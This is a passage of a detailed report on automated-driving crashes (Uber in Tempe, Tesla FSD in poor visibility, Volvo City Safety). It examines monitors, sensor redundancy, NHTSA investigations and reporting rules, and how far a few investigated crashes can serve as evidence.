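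A milder response would make false alarms less harmful. Emergency braking for a false alarm can cause a crash, but gentle braking is only a nuisance, because drivers behind have time to react and passengers notice little more than cautious driving. From 45 mph, a firm but ordinary stop at 3 metres per second squared takes about 73 metres if the braking builds up at the rate Uber permitted. The car had about that distance left at the second label change, so it might just have stopped in time. If it had started braking 2.7 seconds before impact, it would have reached Herzberg's position at about 25 mph, half a second later than it really did, and she might have been most of a metre further across.

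### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

The best evidence about such monitors in everyday use comes from Tesla. Its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, a partial automation system that relies only on cameras, includes a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the detection system in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars.

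In October 2024 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, reports nine crashes, including one fatal crash and one with an injury.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FSD's camera monitor and its perception therefore failed at the same time. Any monitor that depends on the same cameras as the software it checks has this weakness, because glare that hides the car ahead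 may also prevent the monitor from detecting the glare.

Unlike the label-change rule, a detector for poor visibility can warn before there is any obstacle. At 70 mph, a driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 130 metres to stop. In fog that hides everything beyond 100 metres, a warning triggered by the sight of a stopped car comes too late. A warning about the fog itself can come several seconds earlier. Glare is harder to warn about early, because it can appear suddenly when the road turns towards the sun.

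Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. This is weak support for the update, since "affected" could mean an earlier alert that the driver still ignored. The update may have made no difference in the other six crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version also fails to detect poor visibility or warn the driver properly, and it is examining six more recent incidents.

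We cannot tell from nine crashes how often the detector works, because they exclude every drive on which it warned the driver and no crash followed. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes. A companion document with the same title, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), records the end of the preliminary evaluation. It says Tesla claimed in April 2025 to have eliminated the effect of glare with a technique called direct photon counting, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed it or in which cars.

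The missing numbers are the ones needed to judge a monitor. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for the true and false alarms of two versions of the detector, the degraded conditions they missed and the thresholds Tesla used. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view after it first appears, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. Another request asks about changes since April 2023 that reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real cases. Tesla thus faces the same trade-off as Uber between needless braking and missed cases.

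The letter also gives reason to doubt that drivers notice the alerts. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. NHTSA asks why, and what tests Tesla ran to see how the changes affected safety. The drivers who most need the alert are likely to be looking away from the screen, so they could miss a silent yellow message.

Tesla also has a camera that watches the driver. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring does not work in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. People wear sunglasses when the sun is low and bright, which is also when glare is most likely to blind the forward cameras. The two safeguards may therefore be weak at the same time.

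Even a perfect version of this detector would have covered only one kind of unfamiliar input, poor visibility. NHTSA's letter limits this to conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that headlights may deal with darkness and wipers with general rain. The detector would have had nothing to detect in Williston, where the truck crossed the road on a clear afternoon, or in Tempe, where the sensors worked normally on a dry, lit street. It also isn't an OOD detector in the strict sense. NHTSA's questions about how many images of fog, glare and dust Tesla used for training suggest that the detector learns to recognise these particular conditions. Like any classifier, it could fail on a kind of obstruction that was missing from its training images.

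Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall. By the start of December 2026, the agency had announced neither, and Tesla's answers were not public.

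## Would redundancy have prevented the crashes?

Tesla's detector for poor visibility uses the same cameras as the software it checks, so the same glare can cause both to fail. Redundancy is meant to avoid such shared failures. Engineers can add sensors that all feed one list of objects and one braking decision, or they can add a separate function that makes its own decision and can brake without waiting for the main system.

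Uber's test car carried lidar, radar and cameras, and its radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The errors arose after the software had merged the sensor data, so another camera would only have fed the same classification and prediction software. Cruise's robotaxi also had several kinds of sensor and still lost track of a pedestrian.

What the Uber car lacked was a separate function that could brake by itself. Volvo had built one into it.

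### The braking system that Uber switched off

Volvo's City Safety uses its own camera and radar to warn the driver of a collision and then, if necessary, to brake. According to the NTSB, the version in the crashed car could recognise pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as vehicles. It worked for pedestrians and cyclists at speeds of up to 43 mph, and could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist.

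City Safety switched off automatically whenever Uber's automated driving system (ADS) was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. The simulation combined the car's known position and speed with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, using walking speeds and crossing angles based on video from the forward-facing cameras. The simulated system detected that she was on a collision course when she was 50 metres away, fully within the radar's range and the camera's view.

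In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the car's collision-avoidance system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before it. Volvo assumed that the driver did nothing. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

In the 17 successful variations, the slower car reached the crossing point after she had walked past it. A rough calculation makes this plausible. At 1.4 seconds the real car was travelling at about 43.6 mph (19.5 metres per second) and was about 26.2 metres from the point of impact. With steady braking at 7 metres per second squared, its speed on reaching that point would have been

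√(19.5² − 2 × 7 × 26.2) ≈ 3.7 metres per second,

or about 8 mph. It would also have arrived almost 0.9 seconds late, and in that time Herzberg could have walked another metre and a half.

City Safety would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's planner identified the emergency. Its main advantage was therefore that it would have braked as soon as it detected a danger, while Uber's software waited a second and then planned a gentle slowdown. City Safety would have compensated for the planner's rules at least as much as for the errors in perception.

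The simulation also has the advantage of testing a system that Volvo's engineers had built before the crash, whereas the label-change alarm is easy to design after reading the Tempe log. The engineers had to make City Safety tolerable to people driving in ordinary traffic, and nobody chose its settings to suit this pedestrian.

### Ideal sensors on a dark road

Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. The simulated warning came almost as soon as Herzberg was within 50 metres, which left the software almost no time to identify her. But in the recordings from Uber's forward camera, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 38 metres away. Volvo's camera may have been more sensitive than those recordings suggest, but if it was not, the software would have had about 0.6 seconds to recognise her and still start braking on schedule.

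Nobody can check this against data from the crash, because there is no record of what City Safety's sensors would have reported about Herzberg. Uber's system had switched off these Volvo functions, so the module that controls and records them saved nothing about them.

Track tests with real sensors give some independent support. Thatcham Research got an encouraging result with a standard XC90, but it applies to Tempe only to the extent that the track's lighting resembled that on North Mill Avenue. In Euro NCAP's tests, a similar Volvo avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, but the Uber car was traveling more than 6 mph faster than that when City Safety would have begun to brake.

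Darkness is still difficult for automatic emergency braking (AEB) in much newer cars, as NHTSA's preliminary tests of 2025 models showed. The federal standard that the agency wants to postpone to 2031 requires roughly the performance that City Safety would have needed in Tempe. Street lamps made the Tempe crossing easier than an unlit road, but it is still optimistic to assume ideal sensing in a car built in 2017.

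Volvo also assumed that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. In the videos, she looks over her right shoulder towards the car about a second before impact. A person who notices a braking car might hurry, stop or step back. Most of the simulated escapes depended on her continuing to walk, so if she had stopped in front of the car, it might have hit her at low speed.

The car was still travelling slightly faster than City Safety's 43 mph ceiling when the simulated braking began, and it dropped below that speed only about 1.1 seconds before impact. The NTSB does not explain how Volvo's simulation treated this ceiling. If City Safety could not brake above 43 mph, it would have started braking about 0.3 seconds later. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car would then have reached the point of impact at about 20 mph.

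The simulated impact speeds also look low. Slowing by 28 to 30 mph from 43.6 mph would leave the car at 14 to 16 mph, but the three simulated collisions happened at less than 10 mph. The difference may come from including the car's existing slowdown for its turn. The NTSB reports both sets of figures without comparing them.

Volvo ran the simulation itself and had an interest in showing that its product would have worked. The 20 variations covered a range of possible movements, and nothing in the board's account suggests that Volvo chose them by how likely each was, so 17 successes do not mean an 85 per cent chance of avoiding the crash.

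City Safety would probably have begun braking before the impact. Even under the less favourable assumptions about its speed ceiling, the estimated impact speed is about half the actual one. Whether it would have avoided hitting Herzberg altogether depends on how well a camera and radar from 2017 could recognise her at night.

### Why Uber thought the systems were incompatible

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for not running City Safety and Uber's software together. The two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies, so each might have registered the other's signals as reflections of its own. The car's brake module was also not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's if both signaled for braking.

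The two systems' commands might have conflicted in Tempe. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer past Herzberg on the right. A tenth of a second later, City Safety would have commanded emergency braking. A car that brakes hard while following a steering plan calculated for a higher speed may not end up where either system would have put it on its own.

Uber solved both problems in the nine months before it resumed testing on public roads on 20 December 2018. It changed the frequency of its radars so they no longer interfered with Volvo's. It also worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. The NTSB says the priority depends on the circumstances but does not give the rules. Since then, Volvo's warnings and automatic braking have stayed on while Uber's system drives.

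The incompatibility was therefore a real engineering problem, but one the two companies could solve. Uber could also have built its own separate braking function. The NTSB criticised Uber for turning off Volvo's systems "without replacing their full capabilities", which left a distracted operator as the only backup.

A second braking function adds its own false alarms to those of the main system. Uber suppressed its own emergency braking out of concern about false alarms, and the same concern could have been a reason not to use City Safety.

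### When camera and radar must agree

The Model 3 in the Delray Beach crash had AEB switched on. AEB was nominally a backup to Autopilot, but the two shared the same forward camera and radar. Tesla told the NTSB that both sensors had to agree before AEB would brake, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. AEB did not brake in this crash because the sensors never agreed.

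What a second sensor prevents depends on the braking rule. It guards against needless braking if both sensors must agree before the car brakes, and against missed detections if either sensor can trigger braking alone.

Suppose that a camera misses a share m₁ of real hazards and a radar misses a share m₂. If the two make their errors independently, the combined share of missed hazards is

both must agree: m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

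either suffices: m₁m₂

For false alarms, the formulas are swapped. If the camera reacts to a fraction f₁ of harmless situations and the radar to a fraction f₂, the car brakes needlessly in a fraction f₁f₂ of those situations when both sensors must agree, and in a fraction f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ when either one is enough.

Suppose a fleet of cars encounters 1,000 real hazards and a million harmless things such as bridges, signs and shadows. The camera misses 10 per cent of the hazards and raises a false alarm for one in 1,000 of the harmless things. The radar misses 20 per cent of the hazards and raises a false alarm for one in 100 of the harmless things.

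| Rule for braking | Hazards missed | Needless braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Radar alone | 200 | 10,000 |
| Both must agree | 280 | 10 |
| Either suffices | 20 | 10,990 |

Under the agreement rule, the car brakes only when both sensors detect a hazard, so it misses more hazards than it would with either sensor alone but almost never brakes needlessly. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes reduces the misses to 20, but the car brakes needlessly about eleven times for every hazard it responds to.

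These figures rest on the assumption that the camera's and radar's errors are independent. When a hazard is present, the radar must be equally likely to miss it whether or not the camera does. The same must hold for false alarms. At the opposite extreme, the radar also makes every mistake that the camera makes.

| Rule for braking, with complete overlap | Hazards missed | Needless braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
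| Both must agree | 200 | 1,000 |
| Either suffices | 100 | 10,000 |

If the two sensors always make the same errors, a car that brakes when either one detects a hazard will miss five times as many hazards as it would if their errors were independent, and a car that brakes only when both do will brake needlessly a hundred times as often. Real sensors fall somewhere between these extremes. Cameras and radars work on different physical principles, which makes their errors more likely to be independent, but engineers may design both for the same task, which could make some of their errors coincide.

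Both sensors are likely to miss crossing trucks, because Tesla tailored them to rear-end collisions. If each sensor missed 90 per cent of these trucks, and their errors were independent among such trucks, a rule requiring both sensors to detect a truck would miss 99 per cent of them. A rule requiring only one detection would still miss 81 per cent. An average over all hazards would hide these high miss rates, because most hazards are not crossing trucks.

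Changing the rule might therefore have done little at Delray Beach. The camera software apparently detected the truck at some moments, so a car that braked on the camera alone might have slowed down, but how much would have depended on when those moments came. If the car had started braking at 9 metres per second squared when it was one second from the truck at 69 mph, it would still have been going about 45 mph at impact and would have gone under the trailer. Tesla had not designed AEB for crossing traffic, so even two agreeing sensors might not have triggered it.

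Engineers can use different rules for different responses. A car could warn the driver or slow down gently when one sensor reports an obstacle, and brake hard only when both do. A gentle response does little harm if the alarm is false, but it would have achieved little in the Philadelphia crash, where radar probably detected the stopped car only 0.4 seconds before impact.

### Tesla removes the radar

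In 2021 Tesla began dropping radar, leaving cameras as the only kind of forward sensor in its new Model 3 and Model Y cars for North America. Tesla North's *Tesla Says Model 3/Y Deliveries From May 2021 No Longer Include Radar* (2021) quotes the company's announcement that these cars would rely on cameras and neural networks for Autopilot and some safety features. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that Tesla soon began disabling the radar in cars that already had it.

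Rating bodies reacted within days. Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from cars built after 27 April, and that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety planned to remove its top designation. NHTSA stopped listing the affected models as having forward collision warning and AEB. The two safety groups acted because the equipment had changed, so their decisions are not evidence that the cars braked worse without radar.

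Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has given two reasons for the change. In an April 2021 post quoted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*, he argued that cameras deliver far more data per second than radar. He said radar would have to improve the combined signal considerably to justify the complexity of integrating it, and that it was falling behind as image processing improved.

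The amount of data a second sensor produces is a poor measure of what it contributes. Radar can show in a few numbers that an object 80 metres ahead is closing at 30 metres per second, and those numbers are most useful when fog or glare has spoiled the camera's millions of pixels. Musk's point about complexity is stronger, because merging sensors can introduce new faults, as Uber's loss of the radar speed estimate suggests.

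In August 2025 Musk said that Tesla had turned off its radars to make the cars safer, citing "sensor contention". Futurism quotes him asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He also claimed that this ambiguity was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism points out that this was untrue, because Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024.

The invented example supports part of his argument. If the car had been braking only when both sensors detected a hazard, removing the radar reduces missed hazards from 280 to 100, because the car no longer ignores hazards that only the camera detects. Needless braking rises from 10 cases to 1,000. Whether the change makes the car safer depends on how serious each kind of error is, and on whether engineers can then reduce the false alarms by improving the camera software.

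Adding a third sensor and going with the majority would also settle disagreements, which answers Musk's question. Suppose the car gains a lidar that misses 10 per cent of hazards and raises a false alarm for one harmless thing in 1,000, and the car brakes when at least two of the three sensors detect a hazard. If all the errors are independent, it misses 46 hazards and brakes needlessly 21 times, both fewer than with the camera alone. The extra sensor costs money, and the advantage shrinks if the sensors tend to make the same errors.

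### More false braking, or more missed hazards?

NHTSA has investigated both kinds of error in Teslas since the change. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an inquiry into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers typically reported that, at highway speed with nothing ahead, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many of these events happened in sunshine on roads with shadows. After removing duplicates, the agency counted about 25,900 reports but identified no collisions.

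Complaints to NHTSA began rising in November 2021, and the agency found that some of Tesla's data "aligned with" the switch to cameras alone in mid-2021. The example would lead us to expect this, because radar could no longer veto false detections. But the evidence is suggestive at best, since NHTSA does not explain what pattern it saw, and complaints also rose when recalls and news coverage drew attention to the problem. The agency was investigating braking by cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which it distinguishes from braking by AEB.

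Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. NHTSA recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The decline is consistent with Tesla's view that better image processing makes confirmation by radar unnecessary, at least for avoiding false alarms. It does not show how many real hazards the cameras missed, and a system can always reduce needless braking by becoming less sensitive.

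The evidence about missed hazards is weaker. InsideEVs reports that The Washington Post's sources said crashes and near misses increased after Tesla removed the radar, and that Musk had overruled engineers who objected. The sources included nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts. Some former employees spoke anonymously, and InsideEVs doesn't give crash rates for cars with and without radar.

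In the crashes in glare and dust that led to NHTSA's engineering analysis EA26002, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar can measure the distance to a vehicle through glare that blinds a camera, but whether it would have helped depends on how the car combined the sensors. If the car had kept its radar and still required the camera to agree, a blinded camera would have blocked the braking. Radar could have helped only if the car had been designed to slow down, or at least warn the driver, based on radar alone.

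The earlier crashes are another reason not to assume that adding radar would solve the problem. The Teslas at Williston and Delray Beach both had forward radar, and so did the two Fords.

### "Radar Saves Us"

"Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla submitted to NHTSA during the earlier stage of the investigation, may show what Tesla's own staff thought. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA writes that the document appears "particularly relevant" to changes in the detector for poor visibility and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone.

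NHTSA asks for all related emails, meeting notes, technical reports and test records, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes. The letter does not give the document's date, author or findings. The title suggests that someone at Tesla had collected cases in which radar prevented a crash, but a title is weak evidence, since the document could describe a few incidents, a systematic comparison or a proposal that other engineers rejected.

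Other requests in the letter could produce better evidence. NHTSA asks for any poor-visibility tests from before or after the 2021 change, and for comparisons between versions or configurations of the system. It also asks how far away each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately it measures their relative speed. Engineers could begin to replace the invented numbers in the example with measured ones if they had these figures for cameras and radar in the same conditions. They would also need to know how often both sensors failed at the same time.

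Tesla asked for more time to answer some of these questions, and NHTSA extended the deadline for eight of the 24 requests from 12 August to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the request about "Radar Saves Us" and the one about tests around the 2021 change.

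## How far can a few investigated crashes be trusted as evidence?

Only Tesla can supply the figures that would show what its cars lost when it removed their radar. The companies involved also supplied most of the data on the other crashes, and investigators have reconstructed only a handful of those second by second. Those few crashes are a small and unusual sample for judging whole families of engineering methods.

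### Any known crash can become a test

After a crash, an engineer can always design a check that the system would have failed. The alarm that counts label changes is an example, because its thresholds come from the Tempe log itself. A small calculation shows how little such a fit proves. Suppose there are 20 monitors to choose from, and each one sounds at random, independently of the others, in one out of every ten five-second stretches of driving. The chance that at least one of them sounds in the five seconds before a given crash is

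1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Suppose a list contains 20 monitors that cannot detect danger, and each has a one-in-ten chance of sounding before any given crash. Anyone who searches the list after a crash will usually find a monitor that "would have caught" it. A second crash is a much harder test, because the monitor chosen after the first has only a one-in-ten chance of sounding before the second.

The label-change alarm can also be tested on the Cruise crash, where it does badly. Cruise's software labelled the pedestrian correctly and steadily for more than 35 seconds, so there were no label changes to count before the Nissan hit her. The alarm may still be useful, but only for a narrower range of faults than one would expect from the Tempe log.

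Hindsight also changes which facts look important. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more probable than the others did, and gave more weight to the facts that pointed to it. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending. In the Tempe timeline, the switching between "vehicle" and "other" looks like an obvious warning, but before the crash Uber's engineers could have seen such switching only among recordings of some 50,000 runs.

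Warnings written before a crash are better evidence because knowledge of the crash could not have influenced them. The carmakers' tests with crossing vehicles and the NTSB's 2017 recommendation on where Autopilot should work both came before the Delray Beach crash.

### Crashes that never happened

Investigators never see the crashes that a method prevents. Suppose a detector prevents 95 of 100 crashes. Investigators see the other five, and the detector failed in all of them. If it had prevented none, they would see 100 crashes, and it would have failed in all of those too. The failure rate among the investigated crashes is 100 per cent in both cases, so investigators cannot use it to judge how good the detector is.

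Investigations of individual crashes miss the crashes that a system prevented, but comparisons of whole fleets capture them as a difference in crash rates. In 2022 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers share data with the US government, compared cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB). Cars with AEB were 49 per cent less likely to run into the vehicle in front. But this figure measures the whole braking function and does not show what the sensors detected.

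The detailed investigations also favour methods that check intermediate results, because these methods look best where a company happened to record those results and an investigator published them. Uber's software recorded a label and a predicted path for each object, so it is easy to argue that monitoring the labels would have helped. The published records from Williston and San Antonio contain no such information.

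### Who calculated what would have happened?

Much of the evidence about what might have prevented these crashes comes from companies with something to gain from the answer.

| Company | Claim | Its position at the time | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo | City Safety would probably have prevented the Tempe crash | It sold City Safety | Track tests by Thatcham Research and Euro NCAP |
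| Uber | Its software of September 2018 would have braked in time | It was preparing to resume road tests | None published |
| Cruise | Its updated software would have kept the car where it stopped | It was recalling the old software | None published |
| Tesla | An update may have affected three of nine crashes in poor visibility | It was under investigation for a possible defect | NHTSA is examining the update |

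A company's claim can be true even if the company has an interest in the result. Tesla's claim is easier to believe because it is modest, and Uber's because it reflected badly on the software Uber had been running on public roads. But outsiders need to be able to repeat the calculation, and only Volvo's claim has independent support from tests on real cars.

The NTSB cites both companies' simulations and the two sets of track tests together as evidence that Uber's changes after the crash could have altered the outcome. The track tests support one of those changes, which was to leave Volvo's braking switched on, but they provide no evidence that Uber's new classifier or path prediction would have worked.

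### What the reporting rules leave out

Thousands of crashes are never investigated in depth, and the main public source on them is the crash reports that NHTSA collects under a standing order. NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), describes the current rules. The agency expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on partial automation (Level 2) and 5,400 on automated driving systems (ADS).

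| What happened | Level 2 | ADS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Other property damage | No report | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
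| A near miss | No report | No report |

The previous version of the order also covered Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, and it set a one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the deadline was a heavy burden on companies, and that the agency often did not follow up for several days anyway. The longer deadline therefore probably loses little information, but dropping the tow-away rule loses more. Companies must still report a crash in which a driverless taxi hits a utility pole, but if a Level 2 car hits the same pole and is towed, they need not report it unless an airbag deploys or someone goes to hospital.

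In response to comments on the notice, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, total mileage or independent verification. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare technologies. Near-miss reports would add to companies' work, and verification would delay reports that are most useful while the evidence is fresh. The agency can also demand more data once it opens an investigation. These are fair reasons if the purpose is to find defects, but the missing data makes the files of little use for judging an assurance method. Without mileage, nobody can turn the number of crashes into a rate. Senator Markey's office has questioned the data behind Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes", and the published files are not enough to check that claim.

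Companies can also withhold parts of their reports as confidential. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* calculates that Tesla files roughly 85 per cent of all Level 2 reports. In virtually all of them, it withholds the narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD). General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* looked at the public page for NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in poor visibility and found that nearly all of the 55 documents were redacted or were requests for redaction.

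Electrek has tried to work around this by matching the time, place and car model in Tesla's reports with local news. By 15 October 2026 it had identified nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla, and a match shows that the system was in use but not that it caused the crash. In two of the nine crashes, another vehicle rear-ended a Model 3 that had stopped in a motorway lane. The Model 3 may have braked for something that was not there, or stopped because the driver was no longer responding. The narrative in Tesla's report might show which, but Tesla has withheld it.

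Tesla says its data and labelling did not let it find every crash, so some may be missing altogether. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's view that this "could have led to under-reporting" during parts of the period. If a company cannot reliably search its records for crashes in which a system was switched on, the regulator's count will be too low even if nobody hides anything.

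The reported severity of a crash can also change. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla first listed a 2 mph robotaxi collision from July 2025 as "property damage only", then amended the report to say that someone had been taken to hospital. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026) reports injuries in two of the nine poor-visibility crashes, while NHTSA's opening document reports injuries in one.

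### Testing methods on crashes they have not seen

In a fairer trial, similar to a medical one, an independent body would collect sensor logs from a fleet over a fixed period, including crashes, near misses and ordinary driving. A near miss could be any event in which the car had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or came within a second of a collision. Each team would submit its monitor with the thresholds set, without seeing the logs. The body would run the monitors on short stretches of the logs that ended before the outcome, and record the dangers they missed, the false alarms per hour and the seconds of warning.

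The software would have to stay the same throughout. Uber's re-simulation changed several things at once. Tesla kept altering its visibility detector while NHTSA investigated it, so the agency has to ask when each version reached which cars.

Near misses are essential because crashes are so rare. Suppose that a monitor catches every crash in a random sample of *n*. With 95 per cent confidence, its true success rate is at least

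0.05^(1/*n*).

If a monitor catches the one crash it is tested on, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it catches at least 5 per cent of crashes. Even if the Tempe crash had been chosen at random, a monitor that caught it might miss 19 crashes out of 20. Catching ten out of ten raises the minimum to 74 per cent, and raising it to 95 per cent takes 59 out of 59. No public collection of crash logs with perception data is anywhere near that size. Near misses can be collected on a large scale, as in aviation, where NASA has run a confidential system for voluntary reports from pilots and controllers since 1976.

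No published study seems to meet all these conditions. *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020), by Christopher Kuhn and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, working with BMW, comes fairly close. They trained a model on recordings of automated driving, some of which ended with the human driver taking over. The model used only the car's motion and the number of objects detected. On real driving data, it predicted takeovers up to seven seconds ahead with an accuracy above 80 per cent. That accuracy would be far too low for automatic braking, and a takeover is a much milder event than a crash and sometimes needless. But the model had to predict failures that the researchers had not already studied one by one, unlike a rule fitted to the Tempe crash.

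Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from one area, Chandler, and a fixed period instead of picking memorable ones. This avoided another bias, although the reconstructions provide little evidence about perception.

### Was the failure one of organisation?

Some safety researchers would say it is a mistake to look for a missing technical check. They would argue that Uber's software failed in ways developers should expect of unfinished software, and that Elaine Herzberg died because the company had not organised itself to handle such failures.

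The NTSB supplies much of the evidence. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risk of road tests, which the head of operations did alongside other work. Uber applied its drug-testing policy sporadically and did not test the operator in the Tempe crash, even afterwards. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers checked recordings of operators infrequently, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The operator in the Tempe crash had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber told investigators that moving to one operator per car had allowed it to run more test vehicles.

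Carl Macrae developed this reading in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (*Risk Analysis*, 2022). He reanalysed the public investigation reports on the Tempe crash and sorted the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic domain covers what people in and around the company knew, or failed to find out, about their system. Leaving the recordings of earlier jaywalkers unexamined would fit there, although it was also a failure of testing.

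How an analyst models an accident affects which causes stand out. In *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019), Neville Stanton and colleagues applied several accident models to the Tempe crash and found that they gave different insights. A model of what one person sees and expects draws attention to the operator's glances at the console. A model of control at every level, from government down to the vehicle, draws attention to Uber's managers and Arizona's light regulation. None of these models is wrong, but the choice of model partly determines in advance whether the crash will look technical or organisational.

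Koopman, the safety engineer who merged the Cruise timelines, wrote with Beth Osyk in 2019 about what a company should have to show before testing on public roads. The rate of dangerous failures is the software's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the operator mishandles. If early software fails once every 100 miles and an alert operator mishandles one failure in 1,000, there is one dangerous failure every 100,000 miles. If better software fails once every 10,000 miles, but the operator has grown bored and mishandles one failure in five, there is one every 50,000 miles. As this invented example illustrates, better software can make a test programme more dangerous. By this argument, Uber needed evidence about its operators' attention at least as much as it needed a better classifier.

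An organisational account does not tell engineers which technical check to adopt. The NTSB's only recommendation to Uber was to complete a safety management system, a formal, company-wide way of finding and controlling risks. Uber had created a separate safety department by then and expected the full system to take four to five years. A safety manager hired in 2017 would still have had to choose between staging a test with a bicycle, writing a rule about tracking histories and keeping City Safety switched on.

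The organisational explanation is also vulnerable to hindsight and selection bias. Investigators examined Uber's policies because its car had killed someone. They did not similarly audit companies without a fatal crash, which may have had the same gaps. A missing safety plan is a plausible cause, but evidence from one company is not enough to estimate how much such plans reduce the risk.

### What the safety standards require

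Two standards published after the Tempe crash are meant to connect organisation with technique. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers driver assistance and automated driving systems that cause harm although no part is broken. Developers must identify functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. In Tempe, losing the tracking history was an insufficiency, and a person pushing a bicycle across the road was a triggering condition. Developers classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, then try to shrink both hazardous groups. They must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as using Autopilot on roads with junctions.

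UL 4600, published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not have covered Uber's test car. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It lists hazards and design questions that the argument must address, and requires an independent assessment. Developers must also keep checking their claims once the vehicles are in use. For example, a developer that claims its tracker does not lose pedestrians could count lost tracks per thousand miles and treat a count above a set limit as proof that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

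Both standards leave the choice of monitor, proof or sensor to the developer and its assessor, and US federal law does not require companies to follow either one. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary programme to evaluate automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).
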